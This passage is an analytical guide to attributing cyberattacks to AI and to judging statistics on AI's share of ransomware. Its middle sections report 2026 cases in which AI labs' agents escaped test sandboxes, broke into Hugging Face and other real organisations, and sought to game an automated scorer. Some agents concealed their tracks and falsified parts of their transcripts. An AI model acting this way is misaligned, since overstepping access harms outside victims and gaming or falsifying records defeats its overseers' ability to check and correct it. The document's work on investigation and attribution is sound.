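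The grades don't measure how much AI did. The database has a separate scale for that, from "assisted a human" through "semi-autonomous" to "ran on its own", and at least 54 of the confirmed cases must be in the "assisted" group. One is the case of a North Korean who used an AI-altered photo to help him get a job at the security company KnowBe4 in 2024. The use of AI in that case is graded "confirmed", just as it would be if an AI agent had emptied the company's servers on its own.

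GTG-1002 shows the same split between whether AI was used and how much it did. Anthropic's records are good evidence that the attackers used Claude, but the Ars Technica headline *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) is about how much Claude did. The two questions are somewhat connected because the prompts and provider records that can confirm the use of AI are also the best evidence of its extent, though someone still has to examine them for that purpose.

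"Confirmed" also tends to appear when other people repeat a claim. Google's published evidence in the two-factor case fits the database's definition of "strong", since Google inferred the model's role from the script and the flaw. No new evidence had appeared by the time SiliconANGLE called the case "the first confirmed case of its kind", or when the OECD's AI-generated entry stated that explanatory comments and coding patterns "confirmed" that AI had made the exploit.

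### Choosing the words

A precise sentence is harder to exaggerate in headlines. The table below gives the strongest wording that each kind of evidence normally justifies, using ICD 203's terms where a probability is needed.

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest justified wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI found the flaw | An exploit that looks AI-written, or a type of flaw that models are good at finding | "We do not know how the attacker found the flaw. AI may have helped." |
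| AI found the flaw | Dated records in which a model identifies the exploited flaw in reply to an open-ended request, before the flaw was public | "AI almost certainly found the flaw." |
| AI wrote the tools | Tidy comments or a detector's score | "The script has features that are common in AI-written code." |
| AI wrote the tools | Several strong signs, such as a leftover chatbot reply and an invented fact | "AI very likely wrote at least part of the script." |
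| AI wrote the tools | A provider's record of a model writing the same code | "AI almost certainly wrote this code." |
| AI carried out steps under human direction | Speed alone | "The attacker probably automated these steps." |
| AI carried out steps under human direction | An attack framework with no signs of use | "The attacker had software that could have done this with AI." |
| AI carried out steps under human direction | Rapid corrections in the victim's log that no script's author could have foreseen | "An agent likely issued these commands. We do not know whether a person directed it." |
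| AI carried out steps under human direction | A session log that matches the victim's log and includes the attacker's approvals | "An agent almost certainly carried out these steps, with a person approving them." |
| AI ran the intrusion without a human | Instructions that tell the agent to work alone | "The attacker intended the agent to work alone." |
| AI ran the intrusion without a human | A complete session log that matches the victim's log and has no human input after the launch | "An agent very likely ran the intrusion without a human from launch to theft." |

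The strongest wording for the fourth claim is "very likely" because even a complete session log can't rule out that someone was typing in another window.

Attribution reports often rely too heavily on the phrase "consistent with". *Worked Examples*, a companion guide to *Attribution Methodology*, corrects an overconfident claim about "Actor X" by rewriting it as "consistent with reporting on Actor X" at low confidence. The new version is better because it lists the gaps and the competing explanations. But a reader still needs to know how well those explanations fit the evidence. If they fit it as well as the claim does, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence gives no reason to prefer the claim.

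If the freight company had to make a public statement about the invented attack, a weak one might read:

> We have high confidence that the attackers used AI in this attack. They moved at machine speed, and their code has features typical of AI-generated code. We cannot rule out that the attack was fully autonomous.

"AI-powered" could refer to any of the four claims. The confidence level comes with no probability, scripts also run at machine speed, and the style of the code is weak evidence of who ran it. The last sentence suggests the most alarming possibility without evidence for it.

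A sound statement is longer:

> An agent likely issued most of the 2,400 commands on our network between 02:00 and 02:40. Our best estimate is about 70%, and other reasonable assumptions give results between 30% and 90%. We have low confidence in this estimate because we had to guess how common such attacks are and how much weight each piece of evidence deserves. Our main evidence is that 90 of the 120 failed commands were followed within seconds by a correction that fitted the particular error. The strongest alternative is a team of people pasting code from chatbots. A script written in advance is very unlikely. We do not know whether a person directed the agent or how the attacker found the flaw. A model provider's record of an agent issuing the same commands would make us almost certain that an agent was responsible. If we instead found records of somebody asking for each correction in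 a chat window, we would conclude that people ran the attack.

This version separates what the company saw from what it assumed, as ICD 203 requires, so a reader who thinks the base rate is 2% can redo the calculation. The separation matters because attribution involves interpretation. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* points out that the attribution stage recovers no new artefacts and only reasons about the relationships between those already found.

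Under ICD 203, analysts should also explain how a new judgement differs from an earlier one. If the provider's records arrive a month later, the company should publish the new probability next to the old one and say which record changed it.

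## Intrusions by AI labs' own agents

Several times in 2026, AI companies' own agents broke into real systems, usually during tests, with no human attacker directing them. These cases are a rare chance to check how well attribution works, because victims and outside researchers drew conclusions from what they could see, and in the largest case the company's logs later showed what its agents had done.

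### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the machines that process uploads. The intruder then collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face wrote that the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". It described thousands of actions from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and a control channel that kept moving between public services. To the company, the software looked like a framework for security research. It did not know which model the agents used, but considered either a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model without any. It also reported the intrusion to law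 enforcement.

Hugging Face used AI to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events. The hosted models it tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals from a fuller account that Hugging Face released on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, of which 7,677 took place on 11 July. Even that day's average was only one action every 11 seconds, which a few people working in shifts could match.

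### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which didn't know they had done this. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. If Hugging Face had asked whether an OpenAI model was responsible, OpenAI would presumably have found nothing by searching its customers' accounts, because none of its customers was involved.

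According to OpenAI's technical report, the discovery began with an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in its research network. Staff linked the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, the benchmark in which agents must produce working attacks on real flaws. The agents had been storing files in somebody's account at an outside storage service, and on 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in those files. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because of its own break-in. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was when OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same.

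OpenAI's report is more cautious, calling a connection "possible" based on the shared credentials. That seems right, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public places, where another intruder could have found them too. But Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. A server's name can mislead, but the storage account is much stronger evidence because both companies had found it in their investigations before they compared notes.

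OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. OpenSourceMalware, a security podcast, reported that the security community was sceptical. Hugging Face evidently accepted the match, since it titled its timeline "Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion". Critics of Anthropic's GTG-1002 report had wanted this kind of confirmation from a victim.

### What the agents were trying to do

In each ExploitGym task, an agent must attack a piece of test software and retrieve a "flag", a secret text that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model trained to be persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

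Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave one another messages in Artifactory, the program that supplied them with software packages, and they used a flaw in it to reach the internet. On 11 July they uploaded the malicious dataset to Hugging Face, and at 16:07 UTC they ran their first command on one of its machines. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

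OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The two reports differ on the agents' motive, even though investigators could read the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks online. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but wrongly expected the automated scorer to also check how they had obtained them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

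### The attacks linked in September

According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), Reuters reported in early September that thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used a wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. The wiki was a dormant site for German developers. Willison dates the first posts there to 24 May. A moderator noticed them on 2 June and removed them as spam, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. eChai Ventures, in a digest of posts on X, says the agents' test environment blocked writing to the internet, but the wiki accepted edits through the kind of request that normally just fetches a page.

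The researchers published the agents' messages, and others used them to search for more. Axios reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, had his own agent look for the odd names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. A group he belongs to traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. The Express Tribune (2026) carried a Reuters report on six such investigations, one of which counted 18 new sites. Reuters described the behaviour on these sites as closer to spam than to hacking.

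Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* reports messages that shared no names with the original ones. Zenity had expected this because each name was usually a label for a single message, so the lack of shared names is hardly evidence against a link. About a third of the messages used the same technique on new targets and contained similar questions about public data. Zenity suggests that they came from different rounds of a similar task, but says this is unconfirmed.

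Agents used the 18 sites between May and July, before the researchers published anything, so an imitator would have needed to know the agents' style already. Names and phrases are easy to copy once they are public, so reliable dates from the websites are as important as the wording.

On 23 September, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, linked break-in attempts to OpenAI's agents. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) describes three targets, and *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) adds two more.

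| Target | Transluce's conclusion | OpenAI's position by 24 September |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | OpenAI's agents | Confirmed activity on "several Australian government websites" without listing them all |
| Crime statistics body of New South Wales | OpenAI's agents | The same general statement |
| Data USA, a public data website | OpenAI's agents | No confirmation |
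| University of New Mexico's digital library | Similar agents, but unclear whose | No confirmation |
| A cryptocurrency exchange | Possibly OpenAI's agents, unsuccessful | No confirmation |

According to Aleinikov's *Rogue AI Agents Hacked a Government Website* (2026), the shared trace in the first, third and fourth cases was a URL scanner, a service that opens a web page on a user's behalf and reports what it finds. Security analysts routinely use scanners, so this trace is weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger when combined with the agents' behaviour. In Australia and New Mexico, the agents tried to get an ordinary fact or file, failed, and began probing the website for weaknesses.

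The best-confirmed case is in Australia. The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an agent had obtained public and non-public data from a health website in June. Deutscher identifies the website as the health statistics agency's, but Nolan treats the attack on that agency as a separate incident, so it is unclear which attacks OpenAI's statement covers. OpenAI told Deutscher's outlet that the agents had been taking an internal test with questions about Australia.

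Press accounts also disagree about which agents these were. Nolan writes that Transluce tied the Australian and Data USA attacks to the swarm that hacked Hugging Face. Deutscher instead names the swarm that took over the wiki. eChai Ventures reports that the wiki's researchers thought those two swarms were separate. "The same swarm" could mean the same model, the same test or the same message board. Which swarm it was matters little for attributing the attacks to OpenAI, but a good deal for counting incidents.

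Transluce had "strong evidence" of similar activity as early as March 2026, and weaker evidence from November 2025. The earliest event in OpenAI's timeline is from 20 April, when agents wrote a file to Artifactory.

### The RubyGems flood

Another case may have gone unrecognised for months. In May 2026 a flood of malicious or junk packages led RubyGems, a public library of software packages, to stop accepting new accounts. OODA Loop's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* blamed "threat actors", and Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* described thousands of "attacker-controlled accounts". But the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* now includes an entry in which OpenAI's agents reportedly caused the flood.

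If that is right, the early reports correctly recognised automation but assumed that a criminal was behind it. The package names may have contained a clue. OffSeq's *Malicious code in agentoaitestabc123 (RubyGems)* records a package whose name contains "agent", "oai" (a common abbreviation for OpenAI) and "test". A prankster could have chosen that name, so it would have justified asking OpenAI about the package, but not attributing it to the company.

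### The Claude cases

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests, after getting internet access that nobody had intended, according to Sibenco. The AI Incident Database summarises what happened:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but a real company had the same domain name. Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In four runs it continued after recognising that the target was probably real.
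- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library for the Python language. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, from which Claude obtained credentials and got further into the company's systems.
- An unreleased research model couldn't reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

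Anthropic made the cases public nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. The database's summaries leave out how Anthropic found the break-ins and whether any victim had noticed. To the security company, the Mythos 5 case would probably have looked like ordinary criminal activity, since people also plant malicious packages on PyPI.

### How well did the victims do?

Hugging Face is the only victim whose early conclusions can be compared with a lab's logs in detail.

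| Hugging Face's view on 16 July | What OpenAI's records showed |
|---|---|
| An autonomous agent system ran the attack end to end | Correct |
| The software resembled a security research framework | Close, since the agents were taking a security test |
| The model was a hosted one with bypassed safeguards, or an open-weight one | Wrong. OpenAI was running its own models with reduced safeguards |
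| An attacker was running a campaign | Misleading, because nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target |

It correctly identified the AI's role but was wrong about its origin. The thousands of varied actions from many sandboxes pointed correctly to agents, but other signs suggested a spy or a thief. The agents copied source code, collected keys to the company's private network, and encrypted a stolen archive before uploading it in five parts. They also launched much of the attack from a hacked application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, so anyone who traced the connections back would have reached another victim, like Karen in Lin's example.

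One of the agents' tools was a small script on the hacked machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. An investigator who saw only these regular checks might have attributed them to conventional automation and ruled out a language model, even though agents were writing the commands.

The stolen files were a better clue to the origin. The agents went to some trouble to take private data from CyberGym, another security benchmark, and that data would be of little use to an ordinary criminal. Hugging Face's first account did not mention the possibility that an AI company was testing its own models, and few people would have thought of it before July 2026. That possibility now belongs on the list of rival explanations.

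Hugging Face publicly identified an agent five days after the first break-in, and the link to OpenAI came nine days after it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that OpenAI supplied the part of the account that Hugging Face couldn't. Other victims waited longer. The Australian government said that OpenAI didn't tell it about the June attack until 10 September, and the wiki's moderator had treated the agents' posts as spam three months before anyone published the explanation.

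One correct attribution doesn't show how reliable such attributions are. Hugging Face is an AI company with unusual expertise, and a freight company would probably have done worse. None of the cases was an intrusion by a person, so they also can't show how often a victim would wrongly blame an agent for one, a rate needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

The agents were also easier to catch than a criminal's agents would be. They had little reason to hide from Hugging Face, because they were trying to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The Australian case is less clear. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) reports that the company Asymmetric Security found that agents had used private accounts that concealed their searches and a temporary mailbox that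 deleted itself after 48 hours. Asymmetric could not determine whether the concealment was deliberate.

OpenAI also kept logs of the agents' commands and reasoning, which few criminals would preserve for investigators. But METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated to make it look as if they had run a different command. The changes were small, but they are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR's data also missed a small fraction of the activity, and some of its timestamps were reconstructed.

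### Instructed, foreseeable or neither

A criminal who uses an agent to break into a system intends the intrusion, but a company whose own agent breaks in may not have. Investigators therefore also have to ask whether the company instructed the agent to do what it did, could have foreseen it, or neither. The answer may matter in court, since CyberScoop reports that California has sued OpenAI over the summer's attacks.

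OpenAI instructed its agents to hack only test software, but they attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative. Whether OpenAI could have foreseen this depends on what it knew and when. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents, but on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted that decision. On 5 July, staff found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed security tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

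By then another escape was foreseeable. An attack on Hugging Face specifically was less so, although agents had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face keys in May. OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the message board was. It also concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Some of the people who could have acted on the information inside the company didn't have it.

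The Australian case is harder to judge because the task was to answer questions, not to hack anything. In June, few people would have expected such a task to lead to a break-in. That excuse would be much weaker for the attempts that Transluce dates to September, because they came after the Hugging Face incident.

The Claude cases differ in how far the testers directed the attack. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same domain name as its assigned target, so the testers had in effect instructed the attack by mistake, at least until the model recognised that the company was probably real. The research model chose its 9,000 other targets itself. In both cases, anyone who knew that the agents could reach the internet could have foreseen an attack on outsiders, but the testers did not intend one.

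An investigator can usually determine from the agent's logs whether somebody instructed an action. Judging whether the action was foreseeable requires other records, such as earlier alerts, the names of the staff who read them, and the reasons for letting a test continue. The investigator should ask the lab to preserve those as well.

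## Estimating how many attacks involve AI

Security companies and newspapers often state what share of all attacks involves AI. Such a figure combines thousands of separate attributions, so it can be no more reliable than the method used to make them. Anyone producing the figure must also decide which attacks to count and how to treat the many that nobody has examined.

### The MIT Sloan paper

The most notorious figure comes from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two people from the security company Safe Security. In April 2025 it attributed 80.83% of 2,811 ransomware attacks to groups that use AI. (Ransomware locks a victim's files so criminals can demand payment.) Its subtitle makes the stronger claim that 80% of ransomware attacks are "AI-driven".

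Siegel and colleagues listed groups that they believed used AI, then counted every attack by eight of those groups as an AI attack, rather than classifying attacks one at a time. The paper's tables list 815 attacks by LockBit in 2024, 548 by RansomHub, 314 by Akira and 595 by five smaller groups. These add up to 2,272, exactly the number that the paper attributes to AI. LockBit rents its software to other criminals, so this method would count all 815 of its attacks as AI attacks even if only one of those criminals had once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note.

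The total of 2,811 is just as odd, because it equals the 2024 attacks of only ten groups, the eight plus Play and Medusa. Many more groups were active. S-RM, a company that responds to break-ins, dealt with 58 that year, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). Elsewhere, Siegel and colleagues write that the top ten groups account for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. If so, the eight would account for about 65%. Another table lists all ten groups as "AI associated", which would make the AI share of the 2,811 attacks 100%.

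The evidence that the eight groups used AI is weak. For four of them, including LockBit, the paper cites general advisories from the US cyber defence agency CISA. For Akira, it cites a warning that the group was poised to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, but its count covers attacks in 2024. Judging by the sources' titles, only the one on FunkSec is about a group already using AI. FunkSec carried out 74 of the attacks, or 2.6%.

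Siegel and colleagues also treat ordinary criminal behaviour as a sign of AI. They write that LockBit's software uses AI models to decide when to start encrypting, often at night or on weekends, but a simple script can schedule that. They also cite REvil's habit of fitting the ransom to the victim's finances, which a criminal can do by reading the victim's accounts. They call WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017, AI-powered. No language model of that time could have run an attack, so the paper's criteria produce false positives.

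### Objections and withdrawal

Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He objected that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. He monitored many of these groups and said the claim was untrue. He also pointed out that the paper presented Emotet as AI-driven, though he said it had been gone for years. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry in 2017, said he laughed at the title and laughed harder at the methodology.

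In a longer post quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont wrote that people who respond to attacks mostly see "the classics", such as stolen passwords and devices that nobody has updated. This is a good argument against calling the attacks "AI-driven", but AI could still have contributed in smaller ways. Criminals can steal a password with an email that a model wrote, and a responder who knows how the criminals got in may not know whether a model wrote the tools they used afterwards. Beaumont's statement that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing" therefore also went further than his evidence.

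Techzine reports that observers saw a possible conflict of interest, because two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's board and the company was funding the collaboration. The paper's cover shows which authors worked for Safe Security but doesn't mention the board seats or the funding. The paper recommends AI-driven risk assessment and, in support, cites a Safe Security page about its own product.

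MIT Sloan took the paper off its website later in 2025, with a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", and gave an accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Siegel said that he and his colleagues were working on a new version. He said the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that somebody should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare. The original paper, however, had a measurement in its subtitle. A revised version could keep all three points, but it would need evidence from individual attacks to include a percentage again.

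The number had already spread by then. Pixel Envy notes that the TechRadar writer who covered the withdrawal had earlier reported that only 20% of ransomware was *not* powered by AI. The new article said "several outlets" had cited the paper without mentioning that TechRadar was one of them, and the earlier article had no correction.

### The 84% figure

A similar number appeared in October 2026. The headline of CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) gives the figure as a share of attacks, but the first sentence says that 84% of surveyed *victims* had experienced ransomware attacks in which criminals exploited AI. The figure comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) by Semperis, which sells software that protects login systems. Semperis' own summary also gives it as a share of attacks.

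The difference matters. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, and that 69% of the organisations had suffered more than one within a year. Suppose that, of 100 such victims, 69 suffered two attacks each and 31 suffered one, for a total of 169 attacks. If AI played a part in just one attack at each of 84 victims, it was involved in 84 of the 169 attacks, or about 50%.

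The phrase "in some way" may combine two survey answers. Semperis reports that 40% of respondents had suffered an "AI-based" attack and that 44% said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. These add up to 84%, so Semperis may have just added them. That would be correct only if nobody gave both answers. Otherwise the combined figure would be lower, possibly as low as 44%.

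The two groups also have little in common. An attacker who tricks a company's agent into sending out files has used AI for a step of the attack. Someone who logs in to the company's chatbot with a stolen password and reads old conversations has exploited an AI system, but AI did none of the work, so none of the four claims would be true.

Semperis' summary does not explain how respondents could tell that an attack was "AI-based". A victim typically has a ransom note, some locked files, whatever logs survived and perhaps the email that started the attack. That evidence can be enough to establish how the attack began, which Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) covers. Its respondents, in 17 countries, blamed malicious email in 26% of cases, phishing in 24% and exploited flaws in 18%. But a company that finds the email in an employee's inbox still doesn't have the attacker's chat with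 an AI assistant.

People who investigate break-ins describe something much rarer. In November 2026, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described a ransomware attack run partly by a person at a keyboard and partly by an AI agent. Bitdefender had investigated the attack, and it was the first of its kind that Baciu's team had worked on. This doesn't contradict Semperis's figure, which would include an attack with one AI-written email. But many readers of "AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks" will imagine something closer to the attack Baciu described.

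### The victims who said AI helped

In July 2026 Proofpoint, a security company that sells email protection, published another survey. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 65% of organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack said AI had made it more effective. Proofpoint writes on its page for the *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) that the victims "confirmed" this.

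To confirm that AI helped, a victim would need to know that the attackers used it and that the same attack would have been less successful without it. Victims seldom have good evidence of the first, and nobody can observe the second. Most of them probably judged by the quality of the emails. Palmer reports that AI tools were said to have helped with convincing phishing messages and impersonation, and 40% of respondents said the first lure looked so legitimate that the employee suspected nothing. However, criminals have always been able to make a convincing email by copying a real invoice and changing the bank details.

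Respondents may also have been more comfortable blaming AI. They were security professionals whose defences had just failed, and blaming AI is easier than admitting to the board that they missed an update. Still, a quarter of them did cite gaps or misconfigured controls. Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, made a more modest claim than the report's headline findings. He said AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but had improved the attacks that lead to it. He may well be right, but the survey mainly measures how many victims believe AI has improved those attacks.

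### What a database of published cases contains

Surveys record victims' opinions, whereas *AI Hacking Incidents* collects published reports of individual cases. On 17 November 2026 it held 289 of them, with 146 graded "confirmed", 110 "strong" and 33 "suspected".

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published incidents | 5 | 27 | 80 | 177 |
| Incidents in which AI reportedly did attack work | Not given | 0 | 13 | 79 |

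These counts can't sensibly be turned into a share of attacks. SecurityBrief Asia's *AI-driven ransomware attacks surge, most go unreported* (2026) reports that ransomware groups named 7,079 victims on their websites in 2025. Dividing the database's 80 incidents by that number gives about 1%, but the result is meaningless because the 80 include frauds with faked voices, and one entry can cover an operation with dozens of victims.

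Most attacks never become public. The security company BlackFog counted 1,174 publicly disclosed ransomware incidents in 2025, about one for every six victims that the criminals named. An attack enters the database only if somebody also looks for AI, finds it and decides to publish. According to the site, its counts show what people noticed and wrote up, not what happened.

That process favours dramatic cases. Suppose there are 1,000 AI-assisted attacks in a year. In 900 of them a person used a chatbot, and in 100 an agent did much of the work. If companies publish 2% of the chatbot cases and 30% of the agent cases, the public record will contain 18 chatbot cases and 30 agent cases. Agents would account for 63% of published cases but only 10% of real ones. In the database, the share of cases in which AI did attack work rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. Agents improved a lot in that time,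 but they also became more newsworthy, and we can't tell from the database how much each contributed to the increase.

Of the 289 incidents, 201 have a single independent publisher, 57 have two or more, and 31 are known only through other incident databases. Having a single publisher isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the model provider may be the only one with records. But it means nobody else has published a check, and when one publisher is the source for many incidents, a mistake it makes can affect many entries.

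The 31 cases from other databases deserve the most suspicion, because those databases are often compiled from press articles. The OECD's AI-generated entries have already reported a failed AI attack as a data theft and Google's inference as a confirmation. If the next survey of the field counts such entries, it can mistake one company's guess for independent evidence. Tracing each case back to whoever saw the evidence prevents most of these errors, since it shows when several articles and databases all rely on the same blog post and should count as one source.

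### How false alarms inflate a share

Even with a representative sample, a poor test for AI involvement gives a wrong estimate of the share of attacks that involve AI. Suppose AI plays a part in 100 of 1,000 attacks. A test correctly flags 80% of those, which is 80 attacks, and wrongly flags 30% of the other 900, which is 270. More than three quarters of the 350 flagged attacks therefore did not involve AI, and the estimated share is 35% when the true share is 10%.

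This is the base-rate fallacy again, but it distorts a statistic instead of a single verdict. A bigger sample doesn't help, because it reduces only random error. With 1,200 respondents, that error is already down to about two percentage points either way for a figure like 84%, while a bad test can shift the figure by dozens of points.

If we know how often the test errs, we can undo the damage:

**true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)**

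In the example, that is (35% − 30%) ÷ (80% − 30%), or 10%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the false alarm rate were 25% instead of 30%, the same reported share of 35% would imply a true share of 18%, and if it were 34%, a true share of 2%.

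Nobody seems to have measured how often ransomware victims are wrong about whether AI was involved. The table generously assumes that 90% of victims recognise AI when it was involved, and treats each survey answer as a yes or no on whether it was. The columns show the true share of victims whose attacks involved AI at three false alarm rates.

| Survey answer | Reported | If 10% of the rest wrongly say yes | If 30% do | If 60% do |
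|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semperis, "AI-based" attack | 40% | 38% | 17% | Impossible |
| Proofpoint, AI made the attack more effective | 65% | 69% | 58% | 17% |
| Semperis, AI used "in some way" | 84% | 93% | 90% | 80% |

Proofpoint's 65% is compatible with a true share anywhere from about one in six victims to more than two thirds. "Impossible" means that the formula gives a negative number, so those error rates can't both be right. The 84% looks robust in the table only because the formula treats Semperis's count as correct, so it doesn't correct an error in adding up two groups.

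Researchers can estimate a false alarm rate by applying the same test to attacks from before late 2022, when useful language models became widely available, because any positive result would almost certainly be wrong. The MIT Sloan paper's criteria would wrongly flag WannaCry and NotPetya, just as the code detectors that Li and colleagues tried flagged Android malware from before 2018. Researchers could also show survey respondents the evidence from a 2019 attack, with the dates removed, and ask whether AI was involved. The result would only be approximate, since both emails and what people suspect have changed since then.

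### Attacks that nobody counts

Tests also miss AI use. An attacker who asks a chatbot to explain an error message and then types the command by hand leaves the victim no evidence of AI use. Neither does one who uses an open-weight model at home to translate stolen contracts. A method that relies on provider records or recovered prompts may have a false alarm rate close to zero, but its detection rate is probably low. If such a method finds AI in 10% of attacks and catches one in five AI-assisted attacks, the true share is 50%.

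Missing logs cause a related problem. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), which covers the third quarter, reports that among ransomware cases in which investigators could determine how the attackers got in, 28% began with an attack on an exposed service, up from 14% in the previous quarter. If investigators can't always determine how attackers got in, they will be able to establish the use of AI even less often.

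The estimate depends heavily on how undetermined cases are counted. Suppose 40 of 100 incidents have good enough logs to test for an agent, and 12 of those show one. An analyst who counts the 60 untested incidents as "no AI" will report 12%. Leaving them out gives 30%, which is right only if the 40 are typical, and companies that keep good logs may attract different attackers. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 12% to 72%. Beazley Security's wording is a good model because it makes clear which cases are in the denominator.

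Often nobody asks whether an attack involved AI. A company with locked files wants to recover them, and whether a person or a model wrote the script has little effect on how to do that. Pogorelec reports that pressure to resume work can lead businesses to restore their systems before they have established whether the attackers are gone. A company in that much of a hurry is unlikely to save a copy of the disks for someone to study the attackers' coding style. The incident then enters the statistics as ransomware with no mention of AI, and a later reader may conclude that the attackers used none.

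The same survey can overestimate how often one of the four claims is true and underestimate another, so the errors don't cancel out. For example, victims may wrongly blame AI for a polished email and overlook the agent that searched their network. A better estimate would start with a random sample of incidents, such as those reported to an insurer. Investigators would answer the same question about each of the four claims for every incident, with "cannot tell" allowed. They would then check a subset against provider records to estimate the error rates. If the sample came from an insurer, the result would apply only to companies with insurance.

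### Rising numbers

A trend can be informative even if the level is wrong, as long as the error stays the same. If a method always finds one AI attack in five, a doubling of its count means a real doubling. But the error has been changing. In February 2026, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reported the security company's warning that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year. If analysts had gone from checking a quarter of their cases for AI to checking half in the same year, the count would have doubled even if the number of attacks had stayed the same.

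Counting all break-ins avoids this problem, because nobody has to recognise AI for a break-in to be counted. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in 16 days in October 2026, or about 52 a day. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. The increase is far too large to be chance, but the figures don't show what caused it. The article reports a belief that many of the cases involve AI, which is an inference from the timing and from what AI can now do.

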